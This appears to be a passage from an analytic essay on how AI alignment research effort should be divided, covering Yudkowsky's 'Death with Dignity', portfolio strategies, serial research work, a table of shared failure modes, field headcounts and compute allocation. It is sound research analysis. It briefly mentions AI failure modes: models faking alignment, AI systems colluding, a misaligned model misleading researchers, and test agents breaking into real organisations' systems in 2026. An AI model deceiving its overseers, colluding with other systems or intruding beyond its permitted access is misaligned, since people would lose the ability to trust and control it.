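The advice can favour concentrating effort on one thing. Suppose a plan needs three things to go right, with chances of 10%, 30% and 50%, so it has a 1.5% chance overall. Doubling the first chance doubles the total, however low the other two are. Ladish thinks it is legitimate to work on one necessary part of a plan, even if the other parts will probably not be ready in time. If every known plan needs the same part, most of the group should perhaps work on it.

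Playing to your outs favours breadth when different outs need different preparation, or when nobody knows of any. In the second case, Ladish says, it might mean spending most of your time looking for outs, for example by searching for new strategies or exceptionally talented researchers.

Several people who replied to Ladish thought the comparison with a card game was dangerous. A Magic player knows her deck and can count her outs, but researchers never know all of theirs, so one who plays for the outs she can see may destroy others without noticing. Another commenter doubted that the advice would work for 100 people with no shared leadership, because they would probably work at cross-purposes.

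A third objection was that a player who thinks only about winning has no reason to ask whether a drastic measure improves the chance of survival enough to justify the harm it does. The measure may be worth a great deal of suffering if it improves that chance by two percentage points, but perhaps not if it improves it by 0.02 points. The objection seems right, and it applies to any group that treats everything except success as worthless.

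### "Death with Dignity"

Ladish was answering a post by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, about its new "Death with Dignity" strategy. The post appeared on April Fools' Day 2022, but Ladish had heard him make most of the same points at other times. Yudkowsky thought survival so unlikely that people should stop pinning their hopes on it and try to improve the odds a little. He measured "dignity" by the logarithm of the odds of survival, so doubling them counts equally whether they start at one in a million or one in ten. *MIRI's "Death with Dignity" in 60 seconds* explains that people who see no decent chance of success often do nothing, and that a measure that registers small improvements may keep them working.

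The logarithm can mislead when used to choose between plans. Suppose one plan gives a 1% chance of survival, while another is equally likely to leave that chance at 0.2% or 2%. The second is better because its average is 1.1%, but the logarithmic scale ranks it lower, as equivalent to a certain 0.64%. When a commenter raised this problem, Yudkowsky agreed that the plain probability is what matters in the long run, but he defended the logarithm as a guide for people who expect further opportunities. For example, a gambler who will get to bet again shouldn't stake all her money on a 51% chance of doubling it.

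Yudkowsky warns most strongly against schemes that rest on convenient assumptions. Someone meets an unwelcome fact, decides that everyone is doomed if it is true, plans as if it were false, and then does the same with the next one. If she makes three independent assumptions, each with a 20% chance of being true, the chance that all three are true is 0.8%. A plan that works only when all three are true therefore has at most a 0.8% chance of success, so an effort that adds one percentage point under realistic assumptions is better. He thinks that if such a gamble were ever justified, a person could make it only once, and that people who reason this way usually lose count of how many they have made.

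The share of cases left shrinks more slowly if the assumptions tend to be true together. If the first has a 20% chance and each of the other two has a 60% chance once the earlier ones hold, 7.2% of cases remain. Ladish also distinguishes assumptions that are merely comfortable from those that must hold in any future where people survive. Relying on the second kind gives up nothing, because the excluded cases are lost anyway. The two kinds are hard to tell apart, since a person attached to one scheme will tend to believe that nothing else could work.

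Yudkowsky would also keep ordinary ethical limits. He thinks schemes that break them nearly always fail because their inventors overlook the less obvious consequences. Robbing a bank to help the poor, for instance, damages the trust that lets people store and exchange money. Lying about the odds to attract support would make people stop believing those who are honest, who would need to be believed if a real opportunity appeared. Finally, he asks why anyone should give up their ethics for a plan that won't save the world anyway.

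This last reason is the weakest. A small chance of saving billions of people is worth a great deal, and a harmless approach shouldn't be dismissed just because it would probably fail. The practical reasons are better, and they bear directly on s and q. Yudkowsky would treat a plan that seems to have a 40% chance in a complicated and untested field as having practically none. A group that took even part of this advice would put F's chance of success well below its first guess, which would also lower the danger limit.

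He doesn't reject every drastic measure. In *Pausing AI Developments Isn’t Enough. We Need to Shut it All Down*, he called for government policies that could, in some circumstances, include a military strike on a rogue data centre. A commenter who thought this was a good proposal cited the "Death with Dignity" post as a warning against other schemes that resemble it only in sounding extreme.

Ladish considers the two strategies identical and objects mainly to the name. Both men reject plans built on comfortable assumptions and expect violent schemes to fail. They also want people to be ready for an unexpected opportunity, which an accident with F could destroy.

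But they worry about different mistakes. Ladish thinks too few people are trying to come up with good plans, and says a leading alignment researcher had lost motivation after hearing so often that every plan would fail. One critic replied that it is much easier to invent a plan that does enormous damage than one that solves the problem, so the harm done by even a few reckless readers could outweigh the good done by the rest. Ladish answered that people drawn to such plans are usually bad at carrying them out, and gave the Japanese sect Aum Shinrikyo as an example. The example is not very reassuring, because the sect's nerve-gas attack on the Tokyo subway in 1995 killed more than a dozen people.

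## How has AI alignment research answered the question?

AI alignment researchers want AI systems to do what people intend, even if those systems become far more capable than their builders. Many researchers think failure could be catastrophic, and they disagree about which methods could work.

### Covering the assumptions

Krakovna (2017), in *Portfolio Approach to AI Safety Research*, argued that research teams should start from different assumptions, because nobody knows how future AI systems will be designed. Researchers who expect future systems to resemble present ones will test present ones, while those who don't will work on theory or look for safer designs. Researchers also disagree about whether to define a concept such as harm directly or let a system learn it from human feedback, and about whether advanced AI will be a single unit or many separately trained parts.

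In Krakovna's view, a line of research is worthwhile if it helps cover the range of reasonable assumptions. She therefore valued MIRI's controversial theoretical work, which combined assumptions that no other group was exploring. This resembles the earlier advice that a funder should look for approaches that could work even if the shared assumption is false.

The difficulty is deciding which assumptions are reasonable. If researchers disagreed about only four things and could take three positions on each, there would be 81 combinations. A field of 600 people would have about seven people for each combination, which may be too few to make progress. Krakovna doesn't say how to weigh one combination against another, though she mentions the idea of filtering grant proposals for quality and then choosing among the rest by lottery.

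The AI company Anthropic divided its effort by how hard making AI safe might turn out to be. Its *Core views on AI safety* (2023) describes three scenarios. In the optimistic one, existing techniques are largely sufficient. In the intermediate one, catastrophe is possible but a large research effort can prevent it. In the pessimistic one, nobody can make very advanced AI safe, so nobody should build it.

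Anthropic planned to develop both techniques that make AI systems safer and tests of how safe a system is. The techniques matter most in the intermediate scenario. The tests are useful in all three scenarios, including the pessimistic one, where they would supply the evidence needed to persuade governments and companies to stop. The plan therefore covers the possibility that no approach will work, which a list of approaches can easily leave out.

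Its weak point is that a pessimistic scenario may look like an optimistic one until very powerful systems exist, as Anthropic itself warned. Suppose the pessimistic scenario has a 20% chance of being true, and today's models would pass a set of safety tests 80% of the time in that scenario and 95% otherwise. Passing the tests would then lower the chance of the pessimistic scenario only to about 17%.

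AE Studio, a company with its own alignment research team, makes a more direct case for breadth. It works on approaches that it thinks other researchers neglect, which it calls taking "many shots on goal". Although each approach may have only a small chance of mattering, many together have a much better chance. AE Studio also reports that fewer than one in ten alignment researchers expect today's methods to solve the problem before artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broadly human-level abilities, arrives. Its *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey* treats such doubts as support for pursuing neglected approaches.

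The doubts support AE Studio's conclusion only if the neglected approaches are not much worse than the popular ones. The number of approaches tried also matters. If each has an independent 1% chance of success, there is a 39% chance that at least one of 50 succeeds, but only a 5% chance with five. A team of 15 with three people on each approach could pursue only five at a time, so it would have to find out quickly which ones to drop. AE Studio says it provides researchers with engineers and computing power for this purpose.

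A related argument is that if experiments on advanced AI are dangerous, researchers can't rely on evidence to choose between theories, so they should let many schools of thought develop. Physicists, for example, have proposed many incompatible interpretations of quantum mechanics. Pure theory is usually safer than experiments, and a new school needs little more than a few people's time. But after about a century, physicists still haven't agreed on an interpretation, because they lack the evidence that would eliminate the wrong ones. Alignment researchers may have much less time, and would eventually need some way to choose.

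### Do more researchers mean faster progress?

Nate Soares of MIRI doubts that a larger field would solve alignment much sooner. In *A note about differential technological development*, he imagines that alignment needs 1,000 person-years of work. Researchers can divide 900 of them into five-year pieces, so 180 people could finish that part in five years. The other 100 form four chains of 25 years each, in which every step depends on the one before, so adding people can't shorten a chain to less than 25 years.

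*How to parallelize inherently serial theory work* quotes Soares's examples of such work, which include Albert Einstein's general theory of relativity. A second Einstein would not have halved the time the theory took. Soares invented his figures and calls his model simplified, so the figures show only what follows if alignment contains long chains of serial work.

If it does, that is a reason to expect less from adding people to the same approach, but it can also be a reason to try several approaches, since people who can't speed up one chain of work can start others. Suppose nobody knows where a successful theory should begin, and each starting point has an independent 10% chance of being right. If four people each begin at a different point, there is a 34% chance that at least one of them chose correctly, though they would still need 25 years.

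Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* similarly argues that extra researchers in any field speed up progress only if they can divide the work into different useful tasks and then combine the results. Two factories can produce twice as many goods as one, but two teams that write the same paper produce little more than one team would.

Soares also worries that the field's existing approaches are less varied than they look. In a post on the EA Forum, he reviews a range of proposals and argues that they mostly neglect the same difficulty, which is that an AI system's abilities might suddenly extend to many new areas while its alignment doesn't. If he is right, all of those approaches could fail at the same moment.

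The alignment researcher John Wentworth sees some convergence among researchers as a good sign. He says that people have to work through several layers of the problem before they find the real bottlenecks, and that experienced researchers then tend to agree. He gives the example of himself, Scott Garrabrant and Paul Christiano, who came from very different directions and ended up working on basically the same question of what abstraction is and where human concepts come from.

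This agreement is stronger evidence the more independently the researchers reached it. Suppose there are ten candidate problems, and an experienced researcher has a 50% chance of choosing the true bottleneck and otherwise picks one of the other nine at random. If three researchers choose independently and agree, there is a 99% chance that they are right. If two of them simply followed the first, the chance is still 50%. Researchers who read each other's work and apply to the same funders are somewhere in between.

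People who agree on a problem can still take different approaches to it. The three people in Wentworth's example ask the same question, but they could try to answer it in three ways.

Wentworth also objects to funding almost anyone who wants to try. In his experience, most newcomers start with the same few ideas, so a funder who supports 100 of them may be paying for only five approaches. This is a good objection to choosing people at random, but it doesn't apply to a funder who follows Krakovna's advice and looks for assumptions that nobody is exploring.

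### Seven techniques and seven ways to fail

Dung and Mai (2026), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, examined how far alignment techniques share weaknesses. They were interested in defence in depth, which means using several protections at once so that a catastrophe happens only if all of them fail. Extra protections add little if the same conditions defeat them all, as with the five approaches that rested on one assumption.

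They chose seven techniques and seven general "failure modes", which are conditions under which a technique has a real chance of failing:

- Developers are unwilling or unable to bear the cost of the technique, including any loss of performance.
- AI abilities become extreme or improve in sudden jumps.
- AI systems learn early in training to pretend that they are aligned.
- AI systems collude with each other.
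- Something triggers "emergent misalignment", in which training on a narrow bad habit, such as writing insecure computer code, makes a model misbehave much more widely.
- Judging a piece of work is not much easier than doing it.
- What a system learns from alignment training carries over to new situations in a dangerous way.

Dung and Mai then judged, from the existing literature and their own reasoning, which failure modes apply to each technique. Their scores give these totals:

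| Technique | How it works | Failure modes that apply | Unclear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) | People judge a model's answers, and training favours the ones they prefer | 5 | 0 |
| Reinforcement learning from AI feedback | An AI system does the judging, guided by written principles | 6 | 0 |
| Weak-to-strong generalisation | A weaker supervisor trains a stronger model | 6 | 0 |
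| Debate | Two AI systems argue and a person picks the winner | 5 | 1 |
| Representation engineering | Researchers find and change a model's internal representations of concepts such as honesty | 2 | 0 |
| Iterated amplification | A person splits hard tasks into parts for weaker AI systems, which then learn from the combined result | 2 | 0 |
| Scientist AI | A system explains and predicts but doesn't pursue goals of its own | 1 | 2 |

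The first three techniques are fairly cheap and fit the way companies already train models, but they have almost the same weaknesses. All five failure modes that apply to RLHF also apply to the other two, so adding either of them to RLHF would give less protection than the number of techniques suggests.

Debate and representation engineering complement each other much better. The only failure mode they share is dangerous generalisation, which applies to every technique except Scientist AI. Dung and Mai's finding resembles Soares's worry that alignment won't extend to new areas, though they reached it by a different method. They recommend much more research on how to fit debate into current training, since nobody has yet shown that debate works in a leading general-purpose model.

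They also argue that researchers should often prefer a technique with unusual weaknesses to a more reliable one with familiar weaknesses. Suppose RLHF fails 20% of the time. A second technique that fails 10% of the time, but only in cases where RLHF also fails, leaves a 10% chance that both fail. A third technique that fails 40% of the time, independently of RLHF, leaves an 8% chance.

The totals are a rough guide at best, because they count every failure mode as equally likely and equally serious, which is probably wrong. Scientist AI has only one clear failure mode, which is that developers may refuse to pay its cost. If there were an 80% chance of that, Scientist AI would have at least an 80% chance of failing, however safe its design. Dung and Mai suggest that a publicly funded project might be more willing to pay than a private company.

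Some of the scores also conflict with their explanations. Dung and Mai write that systems trained by iterated amplification may be prone to deception and collusion, but they score the technique as prone to neither in their table. Correcting this would raise the technique's total from two to four. They describe the analysis as exploratory and expect later evidence to change it. The pattern among the first three techniques seems the most dependable result, because it follows from how similarly companies would use them.

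### Where the researchers are

The most detailed recent counts of people are in *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025), which estimates that about 600 people work full-time on technical AI safety, twice as many as in 2022. Another 500 work on related subjects such as policy. The figures come from staff pages, LinkedIn and published research, and the final number for each organisation is an intuitive guess. One commenter said that Google DeepMind's safety team was larger than the 30 people listed.

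The organisations classed under interpretability, the study of what happens inside AI models, together have about 120 people. The list shows only eight people, in three groups, still working on agent foundations, the mathematical theory of how an ideal agent would reason and act. It treats MIRI's ten-person technical programme as having closed in 2024. Krakovna had singled out MIRI's research as covering assumptions that nobody else was exploring, so very few people now work on this part of her portfolio.

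These totals are rough because each organisation has only one category. All 40 people listed for Anthropic count towards interpretability, although the company also works on other approaches. Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025) instead estimates staff for each line of research:

| Line of research | Estimated full-time staff | Papers and posts listed for 2025 |
|---|---|---|
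| Reverse engineering of models | 100–200 | 33 |
| Sparse coding, which splits a model's internal activity into simpler features | 50–100 | 44 |
| Monitoring a model's written reasoning | 10–100 | 17 |
| Control, which tries to get useful work safely from models that may be misaligned | 5–50 | 22 |
| Extracting what a model knows but doesn't say | 20–40 | 9 |
| AE Studio's "neglected approaches" | 15 | 3 |

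Arb Research spent only about two hours on each entry, and its wide ranges show how uncertain the estimates are. It also estimates that more than 500 people are "in some sense" working on adjusting models' outputs through further training. That figure is hard to reconcile with a field of 600 unless it includes many company staff whom the other count leaves out. At each of the five large AI companies it compares, safety teams make up less than 5% of the staff.

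Published papers are similarly concentrated. The three main machine-learning conferences accepted 2,328 papers on AI safety from 2019 to the summer of 2026, according to a language model that classified papers by title and abstract. Of these, 657 were about interpretability, 27 about agent foundations and nine about control. Conference counts understate the work of researchers who publish mainly on forums, as many theorists do.

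Effort is also uneven across the problems researchers are trying to solve. Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety's *Orthodox Problems* (2025) links 24 research agendas to the difficulty of specifying human values, but only six to the tendency of goal-directed systems to resist being shut down or corrected.

The division may still be right, because a promising approach should have a lead. Suppose 35 people are enough to get an approach halfway to its ceiling. Under the formula used for the twelve researchers, a lead of 112 people is right if interpretability's odds of success are about nine times those of agent foundations. Some researchers would accept that ratio and others would think it absurd. Interpretability also contains several different approaches, so the field is somewhat less concentrated than it appears from the totals.

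### DeepMind's interpretability team changes course

Google DeepMind's interpretability researchers gave up part of a popular approach in 2025. Its ambitious aim is to reverse-engineer a model by working out what each part computes and how the parts together produce the model's behaviour. Someone who could do this might be able to predict how a model will act in a new situation, or find a hidden goal.

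One of the main tools was the sparse autoencoder, a small network that splits a model's internal activity into features that people can hopefully recognise. In March 2025 the team reported that a much simpler method, called a linear probe, had detected harmful requests better than these features did. The team therefore gave research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority. Arb Research also lists findings by other groups that sparse autoencoders trained on the same data learn different features, and that they can produce features that seem meaningful even from a network whose settings are random.

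Later that year, Neel Nanda and his colleagues on the team published *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, which extended this change to all their work. They had found progress towards full reverse engineering disappointing, and wanted regular evidence that their work was useful. Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety's *Pragmatic interpretability* (2025) describes the alternative as starting from a concrete safety problem, using lightweight tools such as probes, and checking the results on tasks that stand in for that problem.

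The team followed the earlier advice on stopping rules in several ways. It compared its method with one that needed less compute on a task that mattered, it published the failure, and it had other work to move to. Its researchers could also still use most of their skills, since probes and sparse autoencoders are both tools for studying a model's internal activity.

Supporters of the ambitious aim, such as the researcher Leo Gao, think it is too early to give up. They point to progress in finding simpler and more faithful explanations of how small parts of a model work. A full understanding might also apply to future systems on which today's simple tools fail. They consider usefulness on current tasks a poor test, because a sound approach could fail it for years. These arguments give some reason not to abandon reverse engineering altogether, but much less reason for any one team to stay. Arb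 Research's estimate of 100 to 200 people, made at the end of the same year, suggests that plenty of others were still working on it. The team's departure therefore probably did the field little harm, and its members could do more elsewhere.

### When safety research adds to the danger

Some alignment work also makes AI more capable. RLHF, for example, makes models' answers less harmful, but it also helps them follow instructions better, which helped turn them into commercial products. Anthropic has defended RLHF as real safety research, partly because later safety methods were built on it. The company also argues that researchers need to study the most advanced models because some dangers may appear only in them. But it acknowledges that safety research may speed up the arrival of dangerous technology.

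Researchers sometimes justify such work by saying that it advances alignment more than capabilities. Soares rejects this argument. In his model, if AGI is 26 years away, researchers have just enough time to finish the 25-year chains. A project that completed all 900 years of the divisible work but brought AGI two years closer would leave 24 years, which is too few. How much this matters depends on whether long chains exist and how close the deadline is. If AGI were 40 years away, losing two years would do no harm in the model.

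AE Studio takes nearly the opposite view. It thinks alignment will last only if it also makes a model more capable, because further training will then strengthen the alignment instead of removing it. Companies would also have a commercial reason to use this kind of alignment, which deals with the first of Dung and Mai's failure modes.

One example can show both effects. Suppose a method has a 30% chance of working if companies use it. They have a 30% chance of using it if it makes models less capable, and a 90% chance if it makes them more capable. The chance that it both works and gets used is 9% in the first case and 27% in the second. If all other approaches together have an independent 40% chance of success, the first version brings the total to 45%. The second version is better only if the other approaches, with less time, still have more than about a 25% chance. A method that companies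 will readily adopt can therefore be worth some acceleration, but its inventors should count the time it takes away from everyone else. They are also likely to be the most optimistic about it, so the unilateralist's curse applies to them.

Testing can be dangerous too. In 2026, AI agents that OpenAI and Anthropic were testing broke into the computer systems of real organisations, and both companies later paused some of their training or testing. As with other dangerous research, limiting particular steps seems better than stopping all tests. Developers could continue tests that have no connection to outside systems, but would need other people's agreement to run the rest.

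### Paying for more safety research

The amount of effort is less fixed for an AI company than for the twelve, because the company can move computing power from other uses. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models a company that starts with 50% of its computing power on making AI more capable, 5% on safety research and 45% on serving customers. At full speed, the company's AI goes from automating programming to outperforming the best human experts in 18 months. A regulator wants to reduce the chance of catastrophe, but limits how much service customers lose and how long each advance is delayed.

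If the extra computing power for safety comes from customers, AI advances on the original schedule. If it comes from capability research, progress slows, which gives safety researchers more time before each new level of ability. But the company also spends longer at each dangerous level, and customers wait longer for better models. Capability research should contribute if finishing the safety work would free little computing power for customers, which in Gan's baseline means less than 63.5% of the total would go to them afterwards. If they would get more, it is better to take the computing power from customers.

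Gan also finds that the company should do proportionally more of its safety research early, because knowledge gained early reduces all the later risk. If customers give up about 11.5% of their service over the 18 months, well-timed safety research cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 51%. If the chance at full speed is 25% instead, it falls to 14%.

The 75% and 25% are assumptions, as Gan makes clear, so the model can't show how dangerous AI is. It treats safety knowledge as a single stock that grows with the computing power devoted to it, so it doesn't cover how to divide that power among approaches. Suppose all the extra research relied on one assumption that had a 60% chance of being true, and was useless if the assumption was false. The chance of catastrophe would then fall from 75% to about 61%, instead of 51%. A company that doubled its safety research without checking whether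 its projects shared weaknesses could get much less from it than the model predicts.

Pursuing many approaches at once might become easier if AI systems could do alignment research themselves. A company could assign copies of a model to hundreds of approaches, including ones that no human researcher wants to spend a career on. But the copies would compete for the same computing power, and they would not be independent. A blind spot in the model would affect every approach, and a misaligned model could mislead people about all of them.

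Copies can't remove every delay either. *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* explains that researchers can't run every possible AI experiment at once and pick the best result, because there are far too many possibilities and experiments often take place in sequence. Automated researchers might work through Soares's 900 divisible years very quickly and still have to wait for each step in the chains.

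Somebody also has to recognise a correct answer. Suppose automated researchers produce 100 proposed solutions, of which one is right, and human reviewers approve 95% of correct proposals and 5% of flawed ones. They would approve about six, and each would have a 16% chance of being correct. If there were ten proposals instead, still with one right, an approved proposal would have a 68% chance. Automation could therefore greatly reduce the work of trying approaches without making it any easier to tell which one has worked, and a company that trusted the wrong one might not get a second attempt.
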